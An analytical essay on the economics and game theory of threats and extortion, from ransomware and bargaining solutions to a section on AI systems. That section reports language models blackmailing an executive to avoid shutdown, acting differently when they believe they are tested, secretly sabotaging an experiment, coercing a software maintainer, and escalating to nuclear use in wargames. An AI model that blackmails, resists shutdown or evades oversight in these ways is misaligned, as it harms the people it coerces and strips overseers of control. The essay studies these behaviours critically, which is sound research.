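Over the same period, better backups reduced what victims stood to lose, so some would have refused to pay even without any policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) attributes part of the rise in attacks to competition between gangs and to data theft being quicker than encryption. These figures can't rule out that attacks would have risen even faster if more victims had paid.

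Victims have also learned that paying gives them little assurance. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers had recommended paying because they thought the gang had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. But reputation can make a gang's threats credible because outsiders can see it publish the data of a victim who refused to pay, as Rhysida did after the Berlin state government turned down its demand. Reputation doesn't necessarily make the gang's promises to delete data credible, because outsiders can't see whether it has kept them.

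Paying may also give a victim a reputation for paying. SC Media reports that 22% of British organisations that paid faced further extortion. Without a figure for those that refused, we can't tell how much of this was due to paying. A Coveware expert interviewed by the Japanese technology site ASCII (*「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想*, 2026) mentioned a victim who had paid eight times.

A legal ban on payments would be a better test, because gangs can read the law. DCOD credits legal moves against payments by public bodies in North Carolina and the UK with encouraging open refusals, but gives no evidence that they reduced attacks. To find out, researchers would have to compare attacks on the bodies covered by a ban with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after it took effect. Even a strictly enforced ban might not give the bodies it covers any special protection, because a gang that breaks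 in wherever it can may learn only afterwards that the ban covers its victim.

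## Telling threats apart from hard bargaining and lawful punishment

A policy of refusing threats but accepting trades requires a way to tell them apart. If Bob counts too many proposals as threats, he turns down good deals, and if he counts too few, Alice can extort him. Alice must be able to apply the same test, or she can't predict which proposals he will refuse.

Payoffs alone don't distinguish threats from hard bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Suppose Bob's $10,000 is on a sinking boat. Alice has $9,500, and an insurer will pay her $500 if she rescues the money. She also asks Bob for $1,000. If he agrees, she ends up with $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she sails away, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If she rescues the money without charging him, they have $10,000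 each.

These payoffs are the same as in the button threat, and the two cases differ only in the default outcome. Paying Alice for a rescue still looks like a trade because Bob would have lost everything without her, whereas he would have kept everything if the woman with the button had not been there.

### Choosing the default

Stuart Armstrong's payoff conditions for extortion closely match the pattern in the three-step game. The threatener does best if the target gives in, but the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. In both cases, the target ends up worse off than in the default outcome.

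A statement counts as a threat only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than the default. This requirement excludes ordinary haggling. Buyers and sellers often say they will walk away, but doing so would only put both of them back where they started.

But it can be unclear where they started. Suppose Alice owns a mill and has for years sold Bob's bakery its flour for $100 a week. The flour costs her $60 to produce and is worth $300 to him. She now tells him the price is $150 and she will stop deliveries if he doesn't pay. If the default is flour at $100, she meets all of Armstrong's conditions. Bob would pay $50 more than before, and stopping deliveries would cost her $40 a week and him $200. If the default is no sale, he gains $150 by paying and loses nothing if she walks away, so she is offering him a trade.

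In his 1969 article on coercion, which Kiener describes as the most important modern contribution to the topic, Robert Nozick used two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. They usually match, but Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what would normally happen, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so the slave owner is making a threat.

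If Alice owes Bob nothing, he prefers the normal course of events, in which he gets flour for $100, so by Nozick's test she is threatening him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that using a seller's normal behavior as the baseline would turn every price rise into a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, agreed, and suggested that in some cases we should ask what the recipient could have done for himself without the proposal. If another mill would sell Bob flour for $140, Alice's new price is merely unattractive. This question is less helpful if Alice has the only mill, because we again have to ask whether she would otherwise have kept selling at $100.

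Baumann suggests that the default could be what you would have done if you were just maximising your own utility. Taken literally, this doesn't help, because someone doing that would make threats whenever it benefited them. A better default is what Alice would do if she knew that nothing could change Bob's answer. If he will never pay more than $100, she does better to go on selling at that price, so saying she will stop deliveries is a threat. If another baker has offered her $150 for the same flour, she would stop anyway, so she is only warning him.

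This test suits a refusal policy well because it separates pressure that a predictable refusal would remove from losses that would happen anyway. But Bob can't tell whether the other baker exists, and Alice has an incentive to invent one.

The test also covers a lot of behaviour that few people would call extortion. Schelling's house buyer, who bet that he would not pay more than $16,000, threatened to give up a purchase he wanted. Workers who strike for higher pay lose wages, and many would stay at work if they knew their employer would never give way. On the sinking boat, Alice would rescue the money for the insurer's $500 alone, so by this test her demand for another $1,000 is extortion after all.

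### Lawful punishment

Laws also work through threats. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that police and robbers use similar powers, because both can use force to limit what other people can do. Imprisoning a thief costs the state money and harms the thief. If the state does this only to deter theft, and the default is that people are free to steal, then imprisonment meets Armstrong's conditions for extortion.

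An agent that refused every threat of this form would therefore also defy the law. Criminal penalties deter Alice from extorting Bob only if she gives in to the state's threats. Bob needs a test that, if they both used it, would let him refuse Alice's threats and still let her obey the police.

One test comes from the legal scholar Mitchell Berman, who held that a threat is wrongful if carrying it out would be wrong. An employer may fire a worker who is always late, so the employer may also threaten to do so. A robber may not threaten to shoot someone, because the shooting would be wrong. But Kiener describes a type of blackmail that is hard to explain with this test. Reporting someone's crimes to the police is legitimate, yet it seems wrong to threaten to report them unless the person joins a clinical trial.

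Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, adds that the wrongness of the threatened act doesn't explain why the threat is wrong. Picking someone's pocket is wrong, but telling them beforehand mostly helps them guard their wallet. A bluffer who credibly threatens to beat someone up wrongs them without intending to do it. Anderson thinks such threats are wrong because of the power behind them, which often rests on violence that the threatener or similar people have used before. The police have this kind of power too, so we need another reason to treat their threats differently.

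Baumann suggests asking whether a practice makes the average agent better or worse off than if it did not exist. Extortion transfers money and sometimes destroys it, so on average people lose. Retaliation against uncooperative behaviour can keep people cooperating, so on average they may gain. His hardest example is a law that punishes people for not helping someone in an emergency. If a selfish person would normally walk past, the law threatens to make him worse off than that default unless he helps, which is technically extortion. But anyone might need help one day, so most people have reason to support the law.

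Alice's price rise probably passes this test, because people generally benefit when sellers are free to refuse a sale. But the answer depends on how we describe the practice. Letting the only supplier in town cut off customers who have come to depend on her may well leave the average person worse off.

Alice also has no obvious reason to care about the test if she expects only to make threats and never to receive them. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might care anyway, because before it knew whether it would make or receive threats, it would have expected to lose from extortion on average. If its decision is closely enough linked to those of other agents, it might therefore abstain from making threats even when it could profit from them. It is uncertain how many real agents are linked in this way.

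### How threats shape a bargain

Threats can change the terms of an agreement even if nobody carries them out. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, takes as given what each side would get without an agreement. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended this to cases where the players choose their own fallbacks. Each player first names what they will do if talks fail, and the players then divide the gains by the 1950 rule.

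If the players can pay each other, the rule gives each of them their fallback payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. Let *M* be the largest total they can earn together, and let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be their fallback payoffs. Player 1 then gets

(M + t₁ − t₂) / 2.

Lowering the other player's fallback by a dollar is therefore worth as much to player 1 as raising their own by a dollar.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two hot-dog vendors. Each can work at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1.

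| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

The two vendors earn the most together, $680, if the first has the beach and the second has the airport. When they choose fallbacks, the first wants the gap between their payoffs to be as large as possible, and the second wants it to be as small as possible. Both name the beach, which makes the gap $200. The first vendor gets ($680 + $200) / 2 = $440, and the second gets $240. To reach this split, the first works at the beach and pays the second $160 a day to stay at the airport.

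Both vendors would have gone to the beach anyway, so neither is making a threat in the narrow sense. Alice does make one if she names pressing her button as her fallback. The fallback payoffs are then $9,500 for her and $0 for Bob, and the largest total is $20,000, so she gets $14,750 and he gets $5,250. She takes $4,750 from him without pressing the button. In this model, a threat like hers benefits the threatener whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener.

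Nash's model takes for granted that players would carry out their fallbacks if talks failed. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends the analysis to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same division by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, one player gains whatever the other loses. For the vendors, the cooperative part is worth $340 to each, and the competitive part is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. Adding these gives the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, which is $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. When players can pay each other, several other well-known solutions give the same division.

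The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions, one of which is that a player never loses by gaining an extra option. Kalai and Kalai think an arbitrator would naturally want to reward players for revealing their options, or at least not punish them. But Alice's button is also an extra option, and it raises her payoff from $10,000 to $14,750. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces this problem to the contest that sets the payoffs, in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

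### The ROSE value

A later LessWrong post proposed a replacement, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. Suppose a coin toss decides which player moves first. The first mover picks an action and works out how the other would respond out of pure self-interest. The first mover then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. Let *s*₁ be the most player 1 can keep by doing this, and *s*₂ the most player 2 can.

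Whoever moves second can then propose the best plan overall, give the first mover the amount they could have kept, and take the rest. Averaging over the coin toss gives player 1

(M + s₁ − s₂) / 2.

If the first hot-dog vendor moves first and takes the beach, the second could earn $100 by going there too. The first therefore has to leave the second $100 of the $680, and keeps $580. If the second vendor moves first, they can keep at most $140, which leaves $540 for the first. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases, which is $560 for the first vendor and $120 for the second.

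Alice's button is now worthless to her, because pressing it would reduce the total by $10,500 but reduce the amount she must leave Bob by only $10,000. The photographer whose picture is worth $900 to a newspaper gets exactly $900 from his victim.

| Game | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog vendors | $440 and $240 | $560 and $120 |
| Alice's button | $14,750 and $5,250 | $10,000 and $10,000 |
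| Photographer with a buyer | The victim pays $5,450 | The victim pays $900 |
| Vendors, if the first can wipe out the second's earnings at the beach | $490 and $190 | $570 and $110 |

The post proves that under the ROSE value, the players earn the largest possible total and none gets less than they could secure alone. It also proves that giving every player a free way to destroy the others' payoffs would change nothing. If one player can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions like these. The author had no equally convincing proof for games in which both players can act.

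The proof about buttons covers only harm that falls on the target whatever the target does. The last row of the table shows a conditional threat, which hurts the second vendor only at the beach. This threat gains the first vendor $10 under ROSE and $50 under CoCo. A more destructive device could raise the first vendor's CoCo value to as much as $600, but the ROSE value would stay at $570. The author therefore called the ROSE value threat-resistant but conceded that it is not threat-proof.

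A commenter raised a different problem. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Keeping the loaf is worth nothing to him, so under ROSE the customer pays him almost nothing, and he can't recover the cost of the flour. To cover that cost, he would have to agree on a price before baking. A rule that stops threateners from profiting can also stop honest sellers from recovering money they have already spent.

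If players can't pay each other, a game may also have several ROSE solutions, and the players would have to bargain over which to use. Even a perfect rule would only determine how an impartial arbitrator should divide the money. It wouldn't give Alice a reason to accept the decision if she could get more by starting her timer.

Ray and Vohra (2024) limit the effect of threats in another way, for groups whose members might break away. Their solution requires the agreement to give a potential breakaway group at least what it could get by leaving, but doesn't subtract that amount before dividing the gains. Suppose three people are dividing $90, and two of them could earn $50 without the third. An equal split already gives those two $60, so their threat to leave changes nothing. If they could earn $70 without the third, the agreement would have to give them at least $70.

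### When two refusers disagree

Suppose Alice the miller and Bob the baker both refuse to give in to threats, but she thinks the default is no sale and he thinks it is a sale at $100. She asks for $150 for the flour. He regards this as extortion and says he will pay $100 or buy nothing. She knows the flour is worth $300 to him, so she thinks he is threatening to hurt himself to force her price down, and she refuses too. The deliveries stop, which costs her $40 a week and him $200, even though both have followed their policies.

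States can disagree in the same way. Armstrong gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans saw the default as a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought countries could by default station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. If each side had been committed to refusing to give in to whatever it saw as a threat, war would have been more likely.

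One side can also create disagreement about the default on purpose. If Bob accepts any proposal that improves on what normally happens, Alice can start harming him regularly and then demand something in return for stopping, like the slave owner who offered to skip a beating. Bob could instead compare her proposal with what she would have done if she had never hoped to get anything for stopping, but then they may disagree about her motives.

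Contracts, laws and customs help by fixing a default before anyone has a reason to dispute it. Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. If Alice had signed a contract to supply flour at $100 for a year, both would know that her demand for $150 broke it. Without a contract, Bob could limit the damage by sometimes accepting $150, but so rarely that she would earn more by charging $100. She might still regard each refusal as a threat and stop deliveries for good.

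## How present AI systems make and answer threats

Researchers can put a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with kidnappers or governments. The best-known experiment on threats by language models is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study from June 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether 16 models from several companies would harm an employer that obstructed them.

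In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, with instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and plans to wipe it that day and install a system with different goals. In an early version of the test, Claude Opus 4 wrote to Kyle that his wife and the board would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

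This fits the three-step game. In the default outcome, Kyle wipes the system and keeps his secret. The system threatens to reveal the secret, and Kyle can give in by cancelling the wipe.

Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model. It then ran a version with no goal conflict, where the model had no assigned goal and the emails described the new system as having the same priorities and better performance.

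| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% |

In a control version with neither a planned replacement nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

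### Did the threats follow the incentives?

The downsides that might deter a calculating agent from making a threat barely apply to Alex. Sending an email takes almost no effort, and a system due for deletion has little left to lose. Even a small chance that Kyle would give in could therefore make the threat worthwhile.

Kyle would have good reason to believe the threat, because exposing him would have no downside for the system and might by itself delay the wipe. In some runs, models exposed him without threatening him first. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed Kyle's wife, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told every employee. Kyle has much less reason to believe that canceling the wipe would keep him safe, because the system would still have his secret and could use it again the next time someone tries to replace it.

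The blackmail rates measure how often models made threats, but not whether they would have carried them out if the target had refused.

The control version suggests that the models did not threaten people when they had nothing to gain. The version with replacement alone is harder to interpret. A model that cared only about the company's work would have no reason to resist being replaced by a better system with the same priorities. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, as this predicts, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs. Some models wrote that they could not verify the new system's priorities, and others treated their own survival as important in itself. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

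Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Out of 500 runs, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the 107 where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 where it stated that it was in an evaluation.

We would expect this difference from a calculating threatener, since a fictional executive can't save the model from deletion. We would also expect it from a model that has learned to behave well when someone is checking. The model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

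A direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but the model still often broke the rule when it conflicted with the assigned goal.

Claude Opus 4's behavior also depended on its goal. In a related scenario, a supposed competitor asked it for confidential documents. It leaked them in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

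### Was blackmail the obvious move?

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the study irresponsible. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. In his view, they had made blackmail "the only logical result", so the model was following a kind of instruction rather than scheming. He added that, a year later, nobody had seen such behaviour outside tests.

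Much of this agrees with what Anthropic had published. Its researchers revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to blackmail. They added emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with him. Anthropic also acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the news of the wipe may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because a story would not otherwise have included it.

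Anthropic's main answer is that the behaviour also appeared in models it had not tuned the prompts for. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* that he was shocked when prompts developed on Claude also worked on other companies' models. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, adds that earlier experiments had told models that nothing mattered except their goal, whereas Anthropic's prompts never said how important the goal was. He takes the lack of blackmail in the control runs as evidence that the behaviour was purposeful, at least in that it depended on what the model stood to lose.

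Another objection is that blackmail might be justified in a sufficiently extreme scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, attributes a view like this to the blogger nostalgebraist. He also quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who replied that the company still would not want Claude to blackmail anyone in such a scenario.

Sacks is right that the 96% rate in this scenario is very weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. His description of the models as following instructions is less convincing, because the prompts contained no instruction to blackmail anyone and Claude Opus 4 often did it after being told not to. If blackmail was the logical move, the scenario was a good test of whether models refrain from threats that look worthwhile, and most of them did not.

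### Retraining Claude

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of this behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version, traces the problem to a gap in safety training. Nearly all safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools and could not act by itself. When a model was given control of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how AI systems behave. Much of that text was probably science fiction. In a post on X quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as "evil and self-preserving".

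Two findings support this explanation. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were playing another character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

If the explanation is right, the models may have been continuing a familiar story about a cornered machine rather than calculating whether a threat would work. The two are hard to tell apart because characters in stories also have motives. Without a planned replacement, neither the machine in the story nor a calculating model would have a reason to attempt blackmail. A better test would change only whether blackmail could succeed, for instance by making clear that Kyle would go ahead with the wipe whatever anyone revealed about him. A calculating model would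 make fewer threats in that version, but a model continuing a story might not.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system turning down similar opportunities to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

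They then tried training on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI system gives thoughtful advice. The system has no goal of its own to protect in these conversations and no chance to threaten anyone. This training worked as well as training on the best examples that closely resembled the test, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on stories and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

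Sample responses from before and after the advice training show the difference between refraining from threats by calculation and refraining as a norm. Before the training, the model wrote that using the affair might count as blackmail, but that its goal was important enough to justify it. Afterwards, it considered the same threat and rejected it because the threat would be manipulative and the company had the right to replace the model. It did not mention that Kyle might refuse, or any disadvantage to itself.

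Unlike a refusal policy, a norm like this protects even a target who would give in immediately. But it has to hold in situations that training did not cover, including some where an AI system would gain a lot by breaking it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means less than later models' scores because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

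The later scores have a different weakness, because Anthropic published the scenario in June 2025 and models trained on more recent text may have read about it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle much less often when it stated that it was in an evaluation, so a perfect score on a famous test is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new one. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

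### Other companies' models and a case outside the laboratory

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports a search for new kinds of misbehaviour in models from six developers. It describes cases of covert sabotage, help with fraud, mislabelled transcripts and attempts to coach people into disclosing confidential information. None of these is blackmail, so they do not show whether other companies' models have improved on the original blackmail test as Claude has.

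Tests in which models make no threats are still relevant, because a system that can get what it wants directly has no need to threaten anyone. In one scenario, a model objected to an experiment that the AI company employing it had decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, although each sometimes intervened without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for failures and developed the scenario on only some of the models.

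Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside any test. An AI agent working without close supervision submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him, which the researchers describe as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind.

The agent inflicted the harm first, so the pressure on the maintainer came from the prospect of more. Like Alex, the agent lost almost nothing by inflicting it. The case differs from blackmail over a secret, but it weakens Sacks's argument that such behaviour appears only in contrived tests. It doesn't show how common coercion by AI agents is.

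### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models can also threaten each other, and the target can then respond, which Kyle could not do. Wargame studies raised concerns about this in 2024. In one, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In another, models playing through a US–China crisis were more aggressive than national security experts. Most of these studies used single decisions or very simple games, so the models had little chance to build a reputation.

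In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over many turns. They played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

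| Model | Conditional threats | Actions close to what it had announced | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 241 | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins exclude games against copies.)

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%), and carried on as before or escalated after the rest. Payne concludes that the threats failed more often than they succeeded.

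Payne's measure probably underestimates how well the threats worked. Many were meant to deter, such as a warning not to use nuclear weapons. An opponent that carried on with a conventional war after such a warning had done what the threatener wanted, but the measure counts that as a failure. To judge the threats' effect, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

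The models made no concessions in more than 650 decisions, although eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory thing they did was return their forces to where they had been before the crisis.

The rules explain at least part of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. According to the scenarios, backing down would also cost a leader allies or invite challenges around the world, and according to one, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model trying to win had little reason to concede, so its refusals are weak evidence that it would never give in elsewhere.

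The rules also let these leaders gain territory by carrying out their threats, which made the threats unlike Alice's. Like the photographer with a buyer for his picture, they had credible threats but could offer little assurance, because an opponent that backed down had no good reason to expect the other side to stop advancing.

In the game, the models paid attention to credibility. GPT-5.2 made about seven times as many threats as Claude but, in games without a deadline, seldom carried them out. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and kept escalating. Claude usually did what it said it would when the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear.

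Gemini sometimes wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was useful, which resembles Ellsberg's advice that people making threats should seem irrational. It won only four of its twelve games against the other models, so the tactic did not seem to help much.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. In two other games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings because GPT-5.2 had backed down so often before, and then lost to a nuclear attack.

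Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had learned restraint from training based on human ratings, and that deadline pressure could overcome it. Even in its most extreme moves, the model tried to limit its targets and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Its two all-out wars happened because the simulation sometimes made a player's nuclear move more extreme than intended. The restraint looks more like a norm than a calculation, since it lost the model games and partly survived even when the model badly needed to win. But Payne could not examine OpenAI's training. The games with deadlines also had different and often more frightening scenarios, so the deadline alone may not have caused the change.

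If he is right, a norm against aggression may hold only up to some threshold. Opponents without the norm can also exploit a model that has it, as Gauthier's critics feared would happen to people who could not bring themselves to retaliate.

The random accidents resembled Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. Any nuclear move carried a 5% to 15% risk of going further than the player intended, and accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the player responsible knew that the escalation was accidental. The simulation prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and some reasoned that the mistake would make them look more dangerous. Their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

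### Giving AI systems ways to commit

The models in Payne's games could announce their intentions but not bind themselves to them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that puts language models in strategic games, includes versions with stronger commitments. In some, the other party announces its intentions in a message, and in others it has signed a legally binding contract with damages for breaking it. Some of the messages and contracts also appeal to fairness or integrity.

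These variations could help show whether a model is following norms or calculating. A contract with damages changes what the other party has reason to do, but adding moral language to it does not, so a purely calculating model should respond to the contract and mostly ignore the moral language. In these tests the other party commits itself to an action whatever the model does, so they do not involve threats as such. Oesterheld and colleagues have tested language models on threats directly, in experiments on redirecting threats towards surrogate goals.

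Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied simpler agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to accept the whole plan. The plan is binding only if every agent accepts it, and otherwise they all act freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and in experiments the agents earned more than agents trained with several other methods.

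Alice could not use this device to extort money from Bob. If she proposed to press her button unless he paid, he could decline the plan, and she would no longer be bound to press it. The smart contracts that Landis and Schwartzbach studied give the target no such veto, so a threatener who commits first can exploit them. When developers let AI agents make binding commitments, it therefore matters a great deal whether an agent can do so without the other side's consent.

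## How far the conditions would hold among powerful AI systems

Powerful AI would help both the agent making a threat and its target. Anything that helps Bob refuse, such as a way to commit to a policy or prove what it is, may also help Alice threaten him. More capable systems will not necessarily threaten each other less, so each condition for restraint should be considered separately.

### Predicting the target

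A refusal policy protects Bob only if Alice can tell that he has one. If Bob is a person, she has to judge by his reputation. If he is a program and she has a copy, she can threaten the copy 10,000 times and count how often it pays. A target that pays 99.9% of the time would refuse about ten times, so she could distinguish it from one that always pays. In mechanical blackmail, that small difference can determine whether the threat is worth making.

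But the threatener can also test threats on her copy of Bob. Suppose only one wording in a thousand would make the copy give in. If she tries 3,000 wordings, she has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and she can send the real Bob only that one. This is probably the best reason to doubt that readable code would protect AI systems from threats.

Alice also has to know that the copy is genuine and that Bob hasn't changed since he made it. Bob would like to refuse whenever he suspects a test and pay when the threat is real. Claude Opus 4 already behaved very differently depending on whether it stated that it was in an evaluation, so Alice can't assume that the copy's answers show how Bob would respond to a real threat.

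Copies of the same AI model could deter mass threats. One person who ignores a threat sent to ten thousand strangers hardly affects whether the sender tries again. But if all ten thousand use the same model to answer their messages, its policy determines nearly all the replies, and the sender will notice if they are refusals. One developer's training decision could therefore protect millions of people, but it could also expose them all, because a threat worded to work on one copy will probably work on the rest.

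AI systems may become good at predicting people while people still can't predict them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that this would, surprisingly, favour the people. A system has no reason to threaten a person if it can see that they have committed themselves to refusing. But the person can't see whether the system has committed itself to punishing refusals, so such a commitment doesn't influence them.

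The argument works only if Bob can commit. Most people can't guarantee that they would refuse when their lives are at stake, and a system that predicts them well will identify those who would give in. An opaque system may also be able to make commitments that people can check, for instance through a smart contract. And it may not need to prove anything, since Bob should pay if he thinks there is even an 11% chance that it would press the button. Being easy to predict therefore helps someone who can reliably lock up his money, but hurts almost everyone else.

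### Committing, and committing first

An AI system might bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have reason to rewrite its goals to get better at cooperating, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This works only if other agents can observe at least part of its goals. Alice could then give herself a real desire to punish people who refuse her, as MacIntosh proposed.

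Bob might hope that she would reverse the change after he refused, but by then she would want to punish him and so wouldn't want to reverse it. Her developer may be more likely to do so. If the developer can retrain her and would step in to prevent a disaster, her commitment holds only as long as the developer chooses not to intervene.

Bob could use the same technique to make himself reliably refuse. Binding promises are less clearly good for targets. If the photographer with the compromising picture could rewrite his own goals, he could bind himself not to sell it once he was paid, and his victim would pay.

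A developer can give a potential target the advantage of committing first by training it to refuse threats, and announcing this, before anyone has threatened it. But a rival developer can release a system that is already committed to making threats, and systems that can bind themselves within seconds may do so before they have learned much about each other. Their speed helps if they use it to study each other before committing, but makes clashes more likely if they rush to commit.

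### What a threat would cost

An AI system could carry out many threats, such as leaking a secret or deleting files, with almost no loss to itself. But physical conflict could destroy the chips and power stations that the systems need. Even then, people could lose much more than the systems do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) warns that a conflict could be bad for us without being bad for the AGIs fighting it.

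Whoever runs an AI system can easily punish it by switching it off, retraining it or cutting off its internet access. But copies may survive elsewhere, and investigators may be unable to tell whose system made the threat. Punishment would also do little to deter a system that already expects to be deleted, like the one in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

Shared records of what each system has done would make a reputation for extortion harder to escape, and other systems might refuse to trade with a known extortionist. Alice might welcome the publicity, though, if she has many targets and wants to make an example of one. If systems can start again under new names, the records will deter them much less.

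Overlapping values would make Alice reluctant to harm Bob even if no one were watching. Systems that have learned from similar text may well share some values, but similar code doesn't guarantee compatible goals. If two companies each tell a copy of the same model to maximise that company's profits, the copies will have different goals.

### Private information and the default

Powerful AI systems might prove facts about themselves by letting others inspect a copy in a sealed environment, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest. However, inspection won't prove much if nobody can interpret the system's inner workings well enough. Rapid progress also makes it hard to judge who would win a fight, because recent test results may no longer apply.

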